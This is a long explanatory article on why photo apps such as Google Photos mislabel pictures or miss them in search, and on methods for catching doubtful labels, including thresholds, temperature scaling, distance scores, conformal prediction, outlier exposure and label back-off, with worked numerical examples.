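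Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* followed up the story. Neither father had recovered his account, although one had retrieved some of his data from the police. A mother in Colorado got hers back after four months, once the Times raised her case with Google.

### Ask Photos

Complaints about Google Photos since 2024 mostly concern search. In May 2024 Google announced Ask Photos, which uses Gemini to answer questions about a photo library. Google opened it to early users that September, when nearly half a billion people were searching Photos each month, according to Aspinall's *Improved search in Google Photos* (2024). In June 2025 Google paused the wider release for about two weeks to improve the feature, as heise online reported in *Google suspends the AI-supported search function "Ask Photos" for the time being*. When Google resumed the release, it said that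 users wanted more photos, faster, for simple searches such as "beach" or "dogs", so it had built classic search into Ask Photos.

Opinions of the new version differed. In Android Authority's *I hated Google Photos' AI search feature* (2025), a reviewer who had disliked Ask Photos for months loved it after the update. A year later, Android Authority's *If Google Photos search feels worse lately, try this simple fix* collected complaints about irrelevant results, vague summaries and photos that did not appear. Its writer switched Ask Photos off and found search much more predictable.

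An irrelevant search result may be a retrieval error, like the wrong-location sunsets in *PhotoBench*, and a missing picture may have a correct label that the search failed to use.

The most detailed complaint about missing photos, reported in PhoneArena's *Google Photos gets a new toggle*, comes from a man with more than 50,000 pictures, over 400 of them of birds. He used to find his kookaburras by typing "kookaburra", but Ask Photos found none, and a search for "birds" returned six pictures. If his count is right, recall was at most 1.5%. The older search had found kookaburras, so the classifier had probably recognised them, and the fault was more likely in the new search than in the labels. Running both searches on the same day would have been a better test, but he did not report doing so.

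WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2026), an advice column, attributes missing results to a confidence threshold that photos must now pass before they appear. This is possible, since a strict threshold lowers recall, but the column cites nothing from Google to support it. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* reports that other users complained they could no longer find a photo by the words written in it. Searching for text in a photo does not depend on object labels.

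A photo can also be missing from search results because the app has not indexed it yet. MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026) reports that Apple rebuilt the index behind Photos and its other search features and promised that new content would be searchable "almost immediately".

In March 2026 Google announced a switch between Ask Photos and classic search results. Android Authority's *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use* (2026) quotes the head of Google Photos, who said that users had asked for more control. Droid Life's *Google Photos Gets New Attempt at Fixing Its Frustrating Search* (2026) noted that the switch seemed to change only which results appear, so anyone who wanted classic search from the start still had to turn Ask Photos off in the settings. Mangalam's *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic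 search* (2026) reports that the switch was available on the results page by July. Owners can use it to help diagnose a missing result. If a photo appears under "dog" in classic search but not in Ask Photos, a missing label is not the cause.

Wrong matches could soon have larger effects. In *Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*, Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026) describe unreleased code, found in November, that lets Ask Photos carry out tasks. With a single request, they got it to find photos, enhance them and put them in a new album. It showed each step and checked with them before saving, so an attentive owner could still catch a wrong photo. Google had not announced the feature.

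### Why the cases give no error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from public cases, because they include an unknown share of the wrong labels and don't show how many labels somebody checked. In 2021 Google filed over 600,000 reports of abuse material and disabled over 270,000 accounts, but dividing the two fathers' cases by 270,000 would not give the share of accounts closed by mistake. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Times that there could be tens, hundreds or thousands more such cases. He speculated that most people facing such a toxic accusation would keep quiet about it.

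People keep some errors to themselves out of embarrassment and share others out of outrage or amusement. A portrait filed under "dog" gets news coverage, whereas a dog missing from a search for "dog" usually goes unnoticed. Collections of incidents have the same bias because they depend on such reports. The AI Incident Database normally lists an incident only if somebody has reported it elsewhere, and its entry for the 2023 primate test, *Incident 587*, is based on one newspaper article. The number of complaints also depends on the number of users. Google Photos has 1.5 billion monthly users, according to PhoneArena, so it would attract about a thousand times as many complaints as an equally accurate app with 1.5 million.

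A single verified case proves that a kind of error can happen, and the press tests of 2018 and 2023 showed that a repair was still in place on those dates. Neither kind of evidence gives an error rate, even for one person's library. Damien found one wrong picture under "dog", and his screenshot shows a grid of correct ones, but he doesn't say how many photos the search returned.

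## Catching doubtful labels without retraining

Google's fix for the label "gun" is to show it only at very high confidence. A developer can add this rule to a finished classifier because it affects only whether the network's label is shown. Other checks rescale the confidence, replace it with another score, or return several labels instead of one. None of these checks changes the network's weights, so they can use only the information already in its features.

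### Setting a threshold

The right threshold depends on which mistakes the owner minds more. Suppose a wrong label bothers the owner nine times as much as a missing one. If a label has probability *p* of being right, showing it causes an expected annoyance of 9 × (1 − *p*), and withholding it causes an expected annoyance of *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.9, so the app should show labels above 90% and withhold the rest. If a missing label bothers the owner nine times as much as a wrong one, the threshold should be 10%.

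By this reasoning, PhotoPrism's threshold of 0.3 for "cat" suits people who mind a missing photo a little more than twice as much as a wrong one. We can't make the same estimate for Apple's and Google's photo apps because their documentation doesn't include their thresholds.

The calculation treats confidence as a probability, so it works only for a calibrated classifier. If the threshold is 90% but labels with that confidence are right only 70% of the time, labels just above the threshold will be wrong three times as often as the owner was willing to accept.

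### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling tries to correct the confidence by dividing every logit by the same positive number *T*, called the temperature, before softmax:

confidence in a label = exp(its logit ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(logit ÷ *T*) over all labels

A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers the top score. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a validation set of labelled photos that the network did not train on.

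Suppose a classifier has only the labels "cat" and "dog", and its top label leads by 4 on each of ten validation photos. Softmax gives all ten labels a confidence of 98.2%, but only eight are right. The loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy of 80%, which requires a lead of ln 4, or 1.39. The temperature is therefore 4 ÷ 1.39 = 2.89, and it lowers the average loss from 0.82 to 0.50. The developer then applies the same temperature to every new photo:

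| Lead of the top label | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 66.7% |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This never changes which logit is largest, so it cannot reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Vector scaling is more flexible because it gives each label its own multiplier, but it can reduce accuracy.

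Temperature scaling also does little to separate wrong labels from right ones. In the example, the two wrong labels had the same confidence as the eight right ones both before and after scaling. When a classifier has only two labels to choose from, scaling also keeps the photos in the same order of confidence, so a threshold of 98% before scaling accepts the same photos as a threshold of about 79% afterwards. With three or more labels, the order can change. At a temperature of 2, a label that leads its two rivals by 2.8 logits each falls from 89.2% to 67.0%, while one that leads them by 2 and 10 logits falls from 88.1% to 72.7%.

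Guo and colleagues brought the method into wide use in 2017. They simplified Platt scaling, an older technique for two-label classifiers that fits a multiplier and an offset, and found that a single temperature was often the most effective of the corrections they compared. They also found that a 110-layer network became overconfident during training. Late in training, its error rate on CIFAR-100's test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images rose, so its labels became more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, although they did not claim that these caused it.

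Guo and colleagues' diagnosis is now partly out of date, since Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that some of the newest networks were among the best calibrated. The main limitation still applies. Guo and colleagues assumed that validation photos and new photos come from the same source, but a developer's validation photos do not come from the user's family.

### One temperature for bright and dark photos

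In the cat-and-dog example, a temperature of 2.89 gives 80% confidence to labels with a lead of 4. Suppose the family takes ten photos in a dim living room, the top label again leads by 4 on each, and only six labels are right. The confidence is still 80%, which is 20 points too high. No single temperature works for both the dim and the bright photos, because a temperature of 9.87 would lower the confidence to 60% for both, and 80% of the labels on the bright photos are right.

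Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using images with 16 kinds of digital damage at five strengths. Calibration error was low with slight damage and rose significantly as the damage increased, though it stayed well below that of the unscaled networks.

Ensembles, which average the probabilities that several separately trained networks give for the same photo, did better under heavy damage. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. They also found that single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the smaller ones under medium or heavy damage, so an ensemble's larger size does not explain its advantage. But ensembles multiply the computation needed for training and for labelling each photo, a serious drawback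 on a phone.

The damage in these tests was digital, but softening the scores also removed much, though not all, of the overconfidence on Li and Hoiem's photos of new cat and dog breeds. The problem was milder in the newer networks that Minderer and colleagues tested. Temperature scaling takes little computation and is usually worth doing, but a 90% score on an unusual photo may still be too high.

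### Energy and distance

The classifier labeled both the ferret under the table and the dog asleep under a blanket "cat", but only the ferret belongs to a category unknown to the classifier. A score that catches errors on unknown categories may miss a mislabeled photo of a known one, such as the dog.

One alternative to confidence is energy:

energy = −ln(the sum of exp(logit) over all labels)

This is the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, with its sign reversed. Large logits give low energy and suggest that the photo resembles at least one known category. The table gives three photos from the earlier invented collection a set of logits that match their confidence scores:

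| Photo | Logits for cat, dog and rabbit | Confidence in "cat" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a windowsill | 7, 2, 1 | 99% | −7.0 |
| Ferret under a table | 1, −3, −5 | 98% | −1.0 |
| Dog asleep under a blanket | 6, 5.9, 5.3 | 42% | −6.9 |

A confidence threshold of 90% withholds the label on the dog but keeps the one on the ferret. If the app withholds labels with an energy above −4 instead, it withholds the ferret's label but keeps the wrong label on the dog, because all three logits for the dog are high. Energy measures how strongly the photo matches the known categories together, regardless of whether one matches much better than the others.

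Distance scores use the features instead of the logits. For Mahalanobis distance, the developer averages the features of the training images in each category to find the category's centre, written μ. The developer also calculates a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies within categories and which features vary together. If *h* is the list of features for a new photo, its distance from a centre is:

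distance = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

The photo's score is its distance from the nearest centre. When features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's usual spread before combining them. For example, if a fur feature has a typical spread of 4 and an ear feature has a spread of 1, a photo 4 units from the centre in fur has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, but one 4 units away in ears has a distance of 4.

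Nearest-neighbour distance does not need centres. It compares the new photo with the training images themselves and takes the distance to the *k*th closest, where *k* might be 50 or 100:

distance = the length of (*h* − the features of the *k*th closest training image)

Comparing a photo's features with those of individual training images, rather than with the category's centre, helps when a category has several separate groups. If tabby cats and white cats have quite different features, the centre for cats lies between the two groups, where there may be no cats. A strange photo that lands there is close to the centre but far from every training image. However, the app has to store the features of many training images and search through them.

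### Spotting the ferret does not mean spotting the dog

OpenOOD v1.5 is a widely used set of tests for these scores. It measures how well a score separates familiar images from images of unknown categories, regardless of whether the labels on the familiar images are right. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and their ranking of methods broadly matched OpenOOD's. Shin and Kim also used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, but they tested how well scores separated right labels from wrong ones on damaged pictures of known categories.

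The table compares their AUROC figures. Random scores would give 50%.

| Score | Unknown categories, similar images | Unknown categories, very different images | Wrong labels on known categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.8% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Energy | 81.1% | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 74.2% | 62.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 80.5% | 80.9% | 29.9% |

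Energy and nearest-neighbour distance were about as good as confidence at spotting unknown categories, but both were worse at spotting wrong labels. The 29.9% means photos with wrong labels usually looked more familiar than photos with right ones. Two teams ran these tests, each with its own software, so small differences between the columns mean little. A drop of 50 points is too large to dismiss.

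ImageNet networks gave similar results. On three of them, energy's AUROC for detecting wrong labels was 8 to 16 points lower than that of confidence. Mahalanobis distance scored 80.7% on one network and 42.3% on another.

Part of the reason may be that an unusual photo can still get the right label. The classifier may recognise a blurred cat even though it is unlike most of the training images, and may give the wrong breed for a sharp, ordinary picture of a dog. Shin and Kim add that training arranges the features to separate the categories, so a distance measured across all the features mostly repeats information that the confidence already contains.

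Distance scores sometimes do better than confidence. On ObjectNet's photos of household objects, a refined Mahalanobis score that adjusts for a photo's distance from the training set as a whole beat confidence on three of five networks, but was almost 3 points worse on ResNet-50. A developer therefore has to test a distance score on the particular network before relying on it.

### Using two thresholds together

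The two kinds of error call for different checks, so Li and colleagues tried using both checks together. Their system keeps a label only if one score suggests that the category is known and another suggests that the label is right. They tested it on a mix of familiar ImageNet pictures and pictures from unknown categories, and counted every label it accepted for a picture from an unknown category as an error.

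The table shows the share of accepted labels from the vision transformer DeiT-B that were wrong, averaged over all coverage levels. The similar unknown images include NINCO's photos.

| Score | Alone: similar images | Alone: very different images | With confidence: similar images | With confidence: very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.1% | 9.8% | – | – |
| Energy | 35.6% | 21.4% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
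| Mahalanobis distance | 25.2% | 9.9% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 26.1% | 10.3% | 22.9% | 7.9% |

None of the three scores beat confidence on its own, and adding energy to confidence made almost no difference. Adding Mahalanobis distance to confidence reduced the error by about a fifth when the unknown categories looked very different from the known ones, but by only about 6% when they looked similar. The doughnuts that networks mistake for bagels belong to the similar group.

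The comparison also favours the two-score system because, for each level of coverage, Li and colleagues used the pair of thresholds that gave the lowest error on the test images themselves. They prove that adding a second score can never make the result worse when thresholds are chosen this way. A developer has to choose thresholds before knowing which unfamiliar photos users will take.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 pictures as the unknown categories, then tested them with handwritten digits. The second score here was ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing the logits. The table gives the F1 scores.

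| Method | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best possible thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both together | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores performed 1.6 points better than using confidence alone when the thresholds were chosen on other images. Choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered the combined method's performance by 5.9 points. The researchers had set its confidence threshold at 0.927 based on the earlier images, but the best value was 0.371.

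The paper also reports that scores designed for unknown categories did badly when they replaced confidence as the check on known ones, but the evidence is weak. With ViM, a score that combines features and logits, the average error was 20% when ViM checked for unknown categories and confidence checked the label, and 67% when the two swapped roles. The system keeps a label only if both scores pass, so swapping their roles should not change the result, and something else must have differed between the two runs. Shin and Kim's results are a better reason to doubt that success at one task carries over to the other.

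### How CANARY looks for wrong labels

CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, keeps softmax confidence and adds a distance meant to capture information that confidence misses. For example, suppose a network has two features, fur and ears, and two labels, "cat" and "dog", and the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by 2 × fur + ears. A photo with a fur value of 3 and an ear value of 0 gives "cat" a lead of 6, and so does a photo with a fur value of 0 and an ear value of 6. Both get 99.8% confidence, even if no cat in the training set had a fur value near 0.

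The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, and confidence reduces them to one number. For any given photo, small changes to the features affect the confidence along one direction, while small changes in the 767 directions at right angles to it have almost no effect.

CANARY uses those directions as follows:

1. It takes the features of all the training images that the network labels correctly and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most.
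2. It removes the part of the new photo's features that lies along those directions. What remains is called the residual. For ViT-B/16 it has 256 dimensions.
3. It compares this residual only with those of training images in the predicted category, and measures the distance to the 100th closest. If the network labels a photo "tabby cat", the comparison is with correctly labelled tabby cats.
4. It converts the distance into a typicality score, the share of correctly labelled validation photos that have a greater distance. It converts the confidence into a score between 0 and 1 in a similar way.
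5. It combines the two scores, using a weight *w* that the developer chooses on the validation photos:

combined score = *w* × ln(confidence score) + (1 − *w*) × ln(typicality score)

Suppose photo A has a confidence score of 0.60 and a typicality score of 0.02, while photo B has 0.40 and 0.50. With a weight of 0.70 on confidence, A's combined score is −1.53 and B's is −0.85, so a threshold would remove A first despite its higher confidence. With a weight of 0.95, A's score is −0.68 and B's is −0.91, so A ranks above B, as it does on confidence alone.

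Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 sets of pictures each, which makes 385 comparisons with ordinary confidence. CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of them when they measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, and in 379 when they measured AUROC. Its worst loss was 0.0002 in AUROC, or 0.02 percentage points. The average gains were small too:

| Network | Weight on confidence | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of CANARY |
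|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

CANARY's largest gain is with EfficientNet-B4, where it puts the right label above the wrong one in about 9 more of every 1,000 pairs. It still puts 159 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order.

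The 385 comparisons are also far from independent, because 75 of each network's 77 tests use damaged copies of the same ImageNet pictures. They show that CANARY rarely does harm, unlike every other method in the study, but they are weaker evidence about family photos than their number suggests. ObjectNet is closer to household photos, and there CANARY's gain in AUROC ranged from zero on ViT-B/16 to 1.7 points on EfficientNet-B4. On ImageNet-A's difficult photos, CANARY raised EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 0.624 to 0.640, which is still not far above chance.

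Gains from CANARY tended to be larger on networks whose confidence was worse at identifying errors, so a developer can estimate the benefit from validation photos before adding it. Removing the 512 main directions seems to matter less than Shin and Kim's explanation implies. When they varied the number of directions removed, including zero, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. The comparison within the predicted category and the cautious weighting probably matter more.

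CANARY cannot catch a photo that looks typical of the wrong category. If a photo of a dog under a blanket produces the features of an ordinary cat, its residual will be close to those of the training cats, and the high typicality score will support the wrong label. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limitation. They tested only pictures of known categories, so their results don't show whether CANARY would catch the ferret. For ViT-B/16, the method needs about 0.6 gigabytes of stored training residuals, which is little for a server but a lot for a photo app on a phone.

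### When adding distance made things worse

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tried a simpler combination and got the opposite result. Gogulapati measured how well several scores separated the right labels from the wrong ones produced by a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One of these scores was entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads its probabilities over the labels.

| Score | AUROC |
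|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9230 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 |
| Distance from the centre of the predicted category | 0.8224 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.8814 |

Adding distance worsened the ranking most among the labels that the system trusted most. When Gogulapati ranked labels by entropy, 8 of the 5,000 most trusted were wrong, compared with 34 when all three signals were used. An app with a strict threshold would have shown more confident errors after adding distance.

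Both methods compare a photo with its predicted category, but ShiftGuard uses the distance from a single centre, whereas CANARY uses nearby training images. ShiftGuard sets its weights by logistic regression, fitted to predict the probability of an error from 1,000 images, only 76 of which had wrong labels. CANARY sets its one weight to rank right labels above wrong ones, so it can leave nearly all the weight on confidence when distance adds little. Gogulapati suggests that noise in the distance may have reordered the many photos with almost identical high confidence, but did not test this.

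ShiftGuard covers one training run on small, undamaged images, and Gogulapati warns against applying the result to better distance scores or to unfamiliar photos. The result doesn't contradict CANARY's small gains, but it shows that a distance score can contain some information about errors and still make a confidence score worse.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

ShiftGuard also includes a way to choose a threshold that limits the error rate. The developer labels a random set of photos by hand and counts the errors above each of several candidate thresholds. A statistical formula then gives an upper limit on the true error rate for each threshold, accounting for chance in the sample and the number of thresholds tried. The developer picks the threshold that accepts the most photos among those whose upper limit is below a target.

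Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled photos and a target error rate of 5%. The chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 of the photos with 15 errors, a rate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 4.0%. On 10,000 new images, it accepted 84.8%, and 2.05% of those accepted had wrong labels. With only 250 labelled photos, the limits were looser, so the threshold had to be stricter and accepted 70.8% of the new images.

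Conformal prediction is a better-known, related method. It returns a set of labels instead of one, and is meant to include the correct label in a chosen percentage of the sets, such as 90%. To set it up, the developer runs the classifier on *n* labelled photos and records the softmax share of each photo's correct label. For a 90% goal, the developer sorts these shares from highest to lowest and uses the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new photo, the app returns every label whose share is at or above the cutoff.

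Suppose the correct labels of nine photos have shares of 99%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 88%, 80%, 65%, 48% and 35%. The position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the cut-off is the ninth share, 35%. The logits in the energy table give the sleeping dog 42% for "cat", 38% for "dog" and 21% for "rabbit", so its set is "cat" and "dog". The app could index the photo under both labels, so that a search for "dog" finds it, or it could treat a set with more than one label as a sign of doubt and return nothing.

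The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the nine photos and the new one all come from the same source in random order, each of the ten is equally likely to be the one whose correct label has the lowest share. The new photo therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of falling below the cut-off. This holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

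This guarantee applies to the average over all photos, so sets for cats could contain the correct label 97% of the time and sets for rabbits only 60%. It also doesn't limit the error rate among sets with a single label. For example, 80 of 100 photos might get one label, with 10 of those labels wrong, while the other 20 get two labels that always include the right one. Coverage is then the guaranteed 90%, but 12.5% of the single labels are wrong.

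Personal collections can easily break the assumption that all the photos come from the same source. A developer who sets the cut-off with tidy web pictures has no guarantee for dim family snapshots. If the correct label reaches 35% on only three quarters of those snapshots, only three quarters of their sets will contain it. The guarantee also fails for the ferret, because the classifier has no ferret label to put in the set. It gives "cat" 98%, so the set contains only that wrong label and shows no sign of doubt.

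Owners could restore the guarantee for an existing library by labelling a random sample of it, including any photos that no label fits. Each such photo would count as a share of zero. If they made up more than about a tenth of the sample, the cut-off would fall to zero and every set would contain every label, making the sets useless for search. The first few hundred photos would not be a random sample, since they might all come from one holiday. The guarantee would not cover photos taken later, for example with a new phone or of a new pet.

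## Changing the training or the choice of labels

If a network produces the same features for a ferret as for a cat, no threshold or distance score based on those features can detect the mistake. To catch it, a developer has to retrain the network to produce different features for the two animals, or change the labels it chooses from.

### More varied training pictures

Training on more varied pictures of known categories mainly helps the network handle changed conditions. Adding pictures from many more categories can also give it features that aren't needed to tell the usual 1,000 categories apart.

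A vision transformer accepted 69.5% of Bitterwolf and colleagues' photos of unknown categories as known ones, but 51.9% when it was first trained on about 21,000 categories. CLIP, trained on 400 million web pictures, still accepted at least two thirds of the photos. Larger web collections did not close the accuracy gap for rare objects such as Braille note-takers.

The developer pays for the extra pictures and the longer training, but the phone runs a network of the same size. Altering existing pictures is cheaper than collecting new ones but less dependable. A ResNet-50 trained on altered pictures did three points worse than the ordinary version on flawed photos taken by blind people.

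### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds pictures that need no labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained networks and continued their training on a mixture of familiar and unrelated images. The familiar images kept their usual loss. For the unrelated images, the loss was lowest when softmax spread its shares evenly over all the labels:

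total loss = loss on a familiar image + 0.5 × loss on an unrelated image

The second loss is calculated by taking minus the natural logarithm of each label's share and averaging over all the labels. If an unrelated picture shows a teapot, and the network gives "cat" 93.6%, "dog" 4.7% and "rabbit" 1.7%, the loss is 2.40. The loss is lowest, at 1.10, when each label gets a third. Training therefore makes the network less confident about teapots, and the developer hopes the network will also become less confident about things not in the extra pictures.

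The researchers tested the networks on collections they had kept out of training. They set each threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images and counted the familiar images it withheld by mistake.

| Familiar images | Withheld by mistake, ordinary training | Withheld by mistake, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
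| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These are large improvements, although the test collections included random noise and coloured blobs, which are easier to reject than a photo of a ferret. The CIFAR-100 network still had to withhold labels from more than a third of familiar images to catch nearly all the unfamiliar ones. In a version that scored each label independently, AUROC on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 88.8% to 97.1%.

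The extra training took only ten passes through the data for most of the image networks, and 50,000 unrelated images worked almost as well as a far larger collection. Labelling a photo takes no longer afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 so that accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

The choice of unrelated images matters a great deal. When the researchers made them by adding noise to familiar ones, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other kinds of unrelated image. Using CIFAR-10's ten categories as the unrelated images for a CIFAR-100 network hardly helped either. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 network to 10, 30 and then 50 of CIFAR-100's categories, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 78.5% to 85.1%, then to only 85.3%, so adding more categories from the same small dataset soon brought little benefit.

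### Why a "none of these" category is never complete

A developer can also give the unrelated pictures their own label, the network's 1,001st, and an app can return nothing when the network outputs that label. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and report that it did not perform as well as a network with ordinary labels and outlier exposure.

Warden raises a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody knows which pictures belong in a "none of these" category, or how many of each. Pictures of cats share some visible features, but teapots, ferrets, X-rays and the inside of a pocket share only their absence from the label set. Training finds whatever features separate the known categories from the examples that the developer happened to include. If those examples are teapots and X-rays, fur is a good enough sign that a photo belongs to a known category, so the classifier will put a ferret in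 one of those categories.

Adding ferrets to the training data under "none of these" would fix the ferret error but not the mink one. It might also lead the network to put some odd-looking cats there. Warden gives the example of a dog breed that is missing from the label set but looks nearly identical to one that is on it. Training the network to label the missing breed as unknown would make it label some pictures of the listed breed as unknown too.

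The number of "none of these" pictures in the training set also affects the scores. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of cats and "none of these" pictures gives a blurred cat 90% for "cat" and 10% for "none of these". If the developer trains it on ten times as many "none of these" pictures, and the network learns the new proportions exactly, the odds of "cat" fall from 9:1 to 9:10. The score for "cat" drops to 47%, although the photo and the appearance of cats are unchanged. The examples in the category can also leave out many kinds of image. SPOOF produced nearly black images that still reached high confidence after the networks got a "fooling" category.

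### Screening photos first

In the plant-disease app that misclassified a keyboard as a damaged crop, a simpler model could check for leaves before the main classifier runs. If it finds none, the app displays a message that no plant was detected. Checking for leaves is easier than sorting photos into diseases and a "none of these" category because the simpler model doesn't have to tell one disease from another, and leaves look quite different from most things people photograph.

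Warden suggests this from experience and gives no measurements, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user tries the app on 100 plants and 900 other things, and the screening model passes 95% of the plants and 2% of the rest. The disease classifier then receives 95 plants and 18 of the other things, instead of all 900. The five plants that the screening model rejects get no diagnosis. The user also waits for a second model to run, though a small one may be fast.

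A plastic fern would probably pass the screening, as would a real plant whose diseases the classifier never learned. The method also requires a clear definition of which photos are suitable. A crop app has one, but a general photo app is meant to accept everything in the library. It could use screening for specific tasks, such as checking for a dog before naming the breed.

### Asking several networks

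Networks with different random starting weights learn somewhat different features, so their outputs can differ on things that weren't in the training data. A deep ensemble averages their probabilities. Suppose five networks classify a photo of a ferret. Two give "cat" 98%, two give "cat" 5% and rank "rabbit" highest, and one gives "cat" 10% and ranks "dog" highest. The average for "cat" is 43%, so a program with a 90% threshold would not apply the label.

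If all five networks respond to the ferret's fur and ears as they would to a cat's, the average stays at 98%. The tests with fooling images and ImageNet-A showed that such shared mistakes are common. Ensembles therefore protect better against random variation in a single training run than against a gap in the training pictures.

The best evidence for ensembles is Ovadia and colleagues' test on digitally damaged images, where they beat temperature scaling. But an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Outlier exposure adds no computation on the phone, so it is the more practical choice when unknown categories are the main concern.

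### Backing off to a broader label

A classifier can have low confidence in every dog breed but high confidence that a photo shows a dog. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes a system that gives a less specific label when it is uncertain, instead of choosing only between the specific label and none. According to the paper, an earlier algorithm, DARTS, looks for the most specific labels that still reach an accuracy chosen by the user.

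The label set needs a family tree, such as the one in WordNet that places "Siberian husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The share of a broad label is the sum of the shares beneath it. Suppose the family's dog is running through snow, and softmax gives these shares:

- Siberian husky: 40%
- Eskimo dog: 35%
- timber wolf: 15%
- Arctic fox: 6%
- snowmobile: 4%

"Dog" gets 40 + 35 = 75%, and "animal" gets 96%. The app shows the most specific label that exceeds its threshold. If the shares are calibrated, the results for 100 photos with these scores would be:

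| Threshold | Label shown | Right in 100 photos | Searches that return the photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Siberian husky | 40 | "husky", "dog", "animal" |
| 70% | dog | 75 | "dog", "animal" |
| 90% | animal | 96 | "animal" |

At a threshold of 70%, the photo would have no label without back-off, whereas with back-off the owner only loses the ability to find it by searching for "husky". At 90%, the label is nearly always right but of little use to someone looking for one dog among thousands of animal photos.

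Back-off can give an unknown animal a correct label. If the network gives a ferret 50% for "cat" and 45% for "rabbit", "animal" gets at least 95%. But the ferret that scores 98% for "cat" is still labeled "cat", because back-off starts only when the specific label has a low score. Broad labels can also do harm, as when Flickr and Apple applied "animal" to people.

Biologists have used back-off in practice. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) classified insects at five levels of detail. With a threshold of 40%, 80–87% of the accepted labels at the four finer levels were right. Raising the threshold to 90% increased this to 85–92%, but fewer insects got a label at each level.

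Ordinary training does not favor mistakes within the right branch of the label tree. The loss penalizes confusing two dog breeds as much as confusing a dog with a snowmobile if the correct label gets the same probability. *H²EDL* (2026) built the tree into the training and tested the result on photos of aircraft. Accuracy on the exact aircraft model was about the same as with ordinary training, but 46.2% of the wrong answers were models from the correct manufacturer, up from 38.9%. Labeling those photos with only the manufacturer could correct these errors, but more than half of the wrong answers would still be wrong.

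### Ten thousand competing words

A developer can add labels to an image-text model such as CLIP without retraining it. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to detect images that fit none of the real labels. Its method, NegLabel, gives CLIP about 10,000 extra words that compete with the real labels but never appear in the app.

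Suppose the real labels are "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and a photo of a teapot has similarities of 0.15, 0.11 and 0.10 to them. CLIP multiplies these by 100, and softmax gives "cat" 98%. If the app adds the word "crockery", with a similarity of 0.17, the three animals together get only 12%, so the app can withhold the label. The added word doesn't have to name the object exactly, as long as it fits the photo better than "cat" does.

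NegLabel works as follows:

1. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and measures how similar each is to the real labels, using CLIP's text embeddings.
2. It keeps the 10,000 words that are least similar. For each word, it ignores the closest 5% of the real labels, so that one unusual label can't rule out a useful word.
3. It divides the words into 100 groups. For each group, it runs a softmax over the real labels and the group's words, and adds up the shares of the real labels.
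4. It averages the 100 totals. A low average suggests an unknown category.

The groups limit the harm from a chance match between a familiar photo and one of the words.

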